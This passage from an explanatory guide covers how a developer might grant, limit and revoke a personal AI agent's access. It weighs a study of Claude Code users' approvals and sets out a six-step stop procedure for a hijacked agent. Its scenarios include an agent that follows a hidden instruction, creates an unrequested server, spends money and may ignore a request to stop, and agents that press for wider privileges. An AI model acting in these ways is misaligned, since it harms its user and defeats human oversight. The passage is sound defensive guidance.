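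This is a plausible account of how supervision changes, but the study can't show whether the experienced users were safer, because it didn't compare how much harm the two groups suffered. Answering that would require counting what went wrong for similar people doing similar work with different amounts of approval.

The interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input anyway.

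Other causes could explain part of the rise in auto-approval. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have needed time to find the setting they preferred. Users who lost work early may also have given up before their 750th session, which would leave the more satisfied users in the data.

The developer should be especially careful about applying the result to her mail. The study's figures on auto-approval and interruptions come from one company's coding product, and Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many users were probably still at the screen when the agent finished, whereas someone whose agent answers clients at night can't interrupt it.

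Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard. Claude made these classifications and often overestimated how much people were involved. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about typical use, but a personal agent that took 200 actions a day at that rate would still take one or two irreversible ones.

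### Rules for moving up or down

The developer should widen one grant at a time. If she adds a client's mail and a new folder in the same week and then finds a leak, she won't know which change caused it. Before each step, she should try to break the hard limit to check that it works, and confirm that she can undo the damage and that the worst outcome stays below the loss she decided she could bear.

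Temporary access is better than a permanent increase. OpenAI recommends that companies grant access for a limited time, and individuals can easily do the same. If the agent needs the live shop's logs to find a fault, she can export the relevant hour of logs and delete the copy afterwards. If the coding agent needs an extra website, she can take it off the allowed list when the job ends.

The developer must also make the decision herself. The six agencies say that a system's designers or operators should decide when it needs human approval, and that agents must not change their own privileges. She therefore keeps the policy where no agent can edit it. When an agent asks for more access to finish a job, she can wait until the next day to answer, which removes most of the pressure to click "allow".

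Reducing the agent's access should be much easier than expanding it. If she withdraws access unnecessarily, she has to do some hours of manual work, but if she wrongly delays, an attacker may get another day. So if one of the events in the last column happens, she withdraws the grant without waiting for proof and investigates afterwards.

Changes such as a new model, tool, data source or kind of task call for a new review even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. Zheng and colleagues advise OpenClaw users to recheck their settings after every upgrade, install security fixes immediately, and wait three to five days before installing other updates while watching for reports of problems. The developer can't choose when a cloud service updates, so she should review its permissions once a month and remove any connection she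 no longer uses.

### The stop procedure

Before anything goes wrong, the developer also needs to know how to shut everything down. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC urges organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which says individuals are among those at risk, recommends a plan for cases where an agent "did something it shouldn't".

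Suppose that on a Saturday morning she finds a server in the test account that she never asked for, and the $50 is gone. She takes these steps in order:

1. **Halt the agent.** She pauses the virtual machine from outside instead of asking the agent to stop, because a hijacked agent may not obey. Pausing also preserves the evidence, which deleting the machine would destroy. She then stops the unknown server in the test account.
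2. **Revoke its tokens.** She cancels the agent's logins for the test account and the code-hosting service, then tries the old tokens to confirm that both services reject them.
3. **Change exposed secrets.** From her phone or another clean device, she replaces every password and key that the agent could have read, including the test passwords. Doing this before the first two steps could hand the new secrets to the attacker.
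4. **Inspect the logs and memory.** She looks in the cloud provider's log for the first action she can't explain, and then for whatever the agent read just before it. She also checks what the agent saved, and looks for new logins, scheduled jobs and altered scripts.
5. **Restore.** She deletes the virtual machine and builds a new one from the last version of the project that she reviewed. She clears the agent's memory unless she has a copy from before the trouble began. If she restored earlier, the same hidden instruction could damage the new copy.
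6. **Tell those affected.** She tells the client that someone may have copied the shop's code, what else the agent could reach, and what she has changed. Privacy law may set a deadline if personal data leaked.

This order should change when someone else can still prevent a loss. If the agent had given a client false bank details, she would need to phone the client as soon as she had halted the agent, before spending an hour on passwords. The same applies to a bank that can stop a payment.

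The order also helps when she isn't sure what happened, because the first two steps take a few minutes and do little harm if the alarm is false. She can do those first, then look at the logs before deciding whether to rebuild everything.

OpenAI advises companies to practise their response before they give agents broad autonomy, and to write down in advance what they require before an agent resumes work. One rehearsal is probably enough for the developer to discover problems, such as being unable to reach the virtual machine from her phone or having forgotten where one of the tokens came from. She could decide to restart the agent only once she knows the cause of the damage or has added a hard limit that would have prevented it. The agent then starts again at the levels in the table, even if it had earned more access before.
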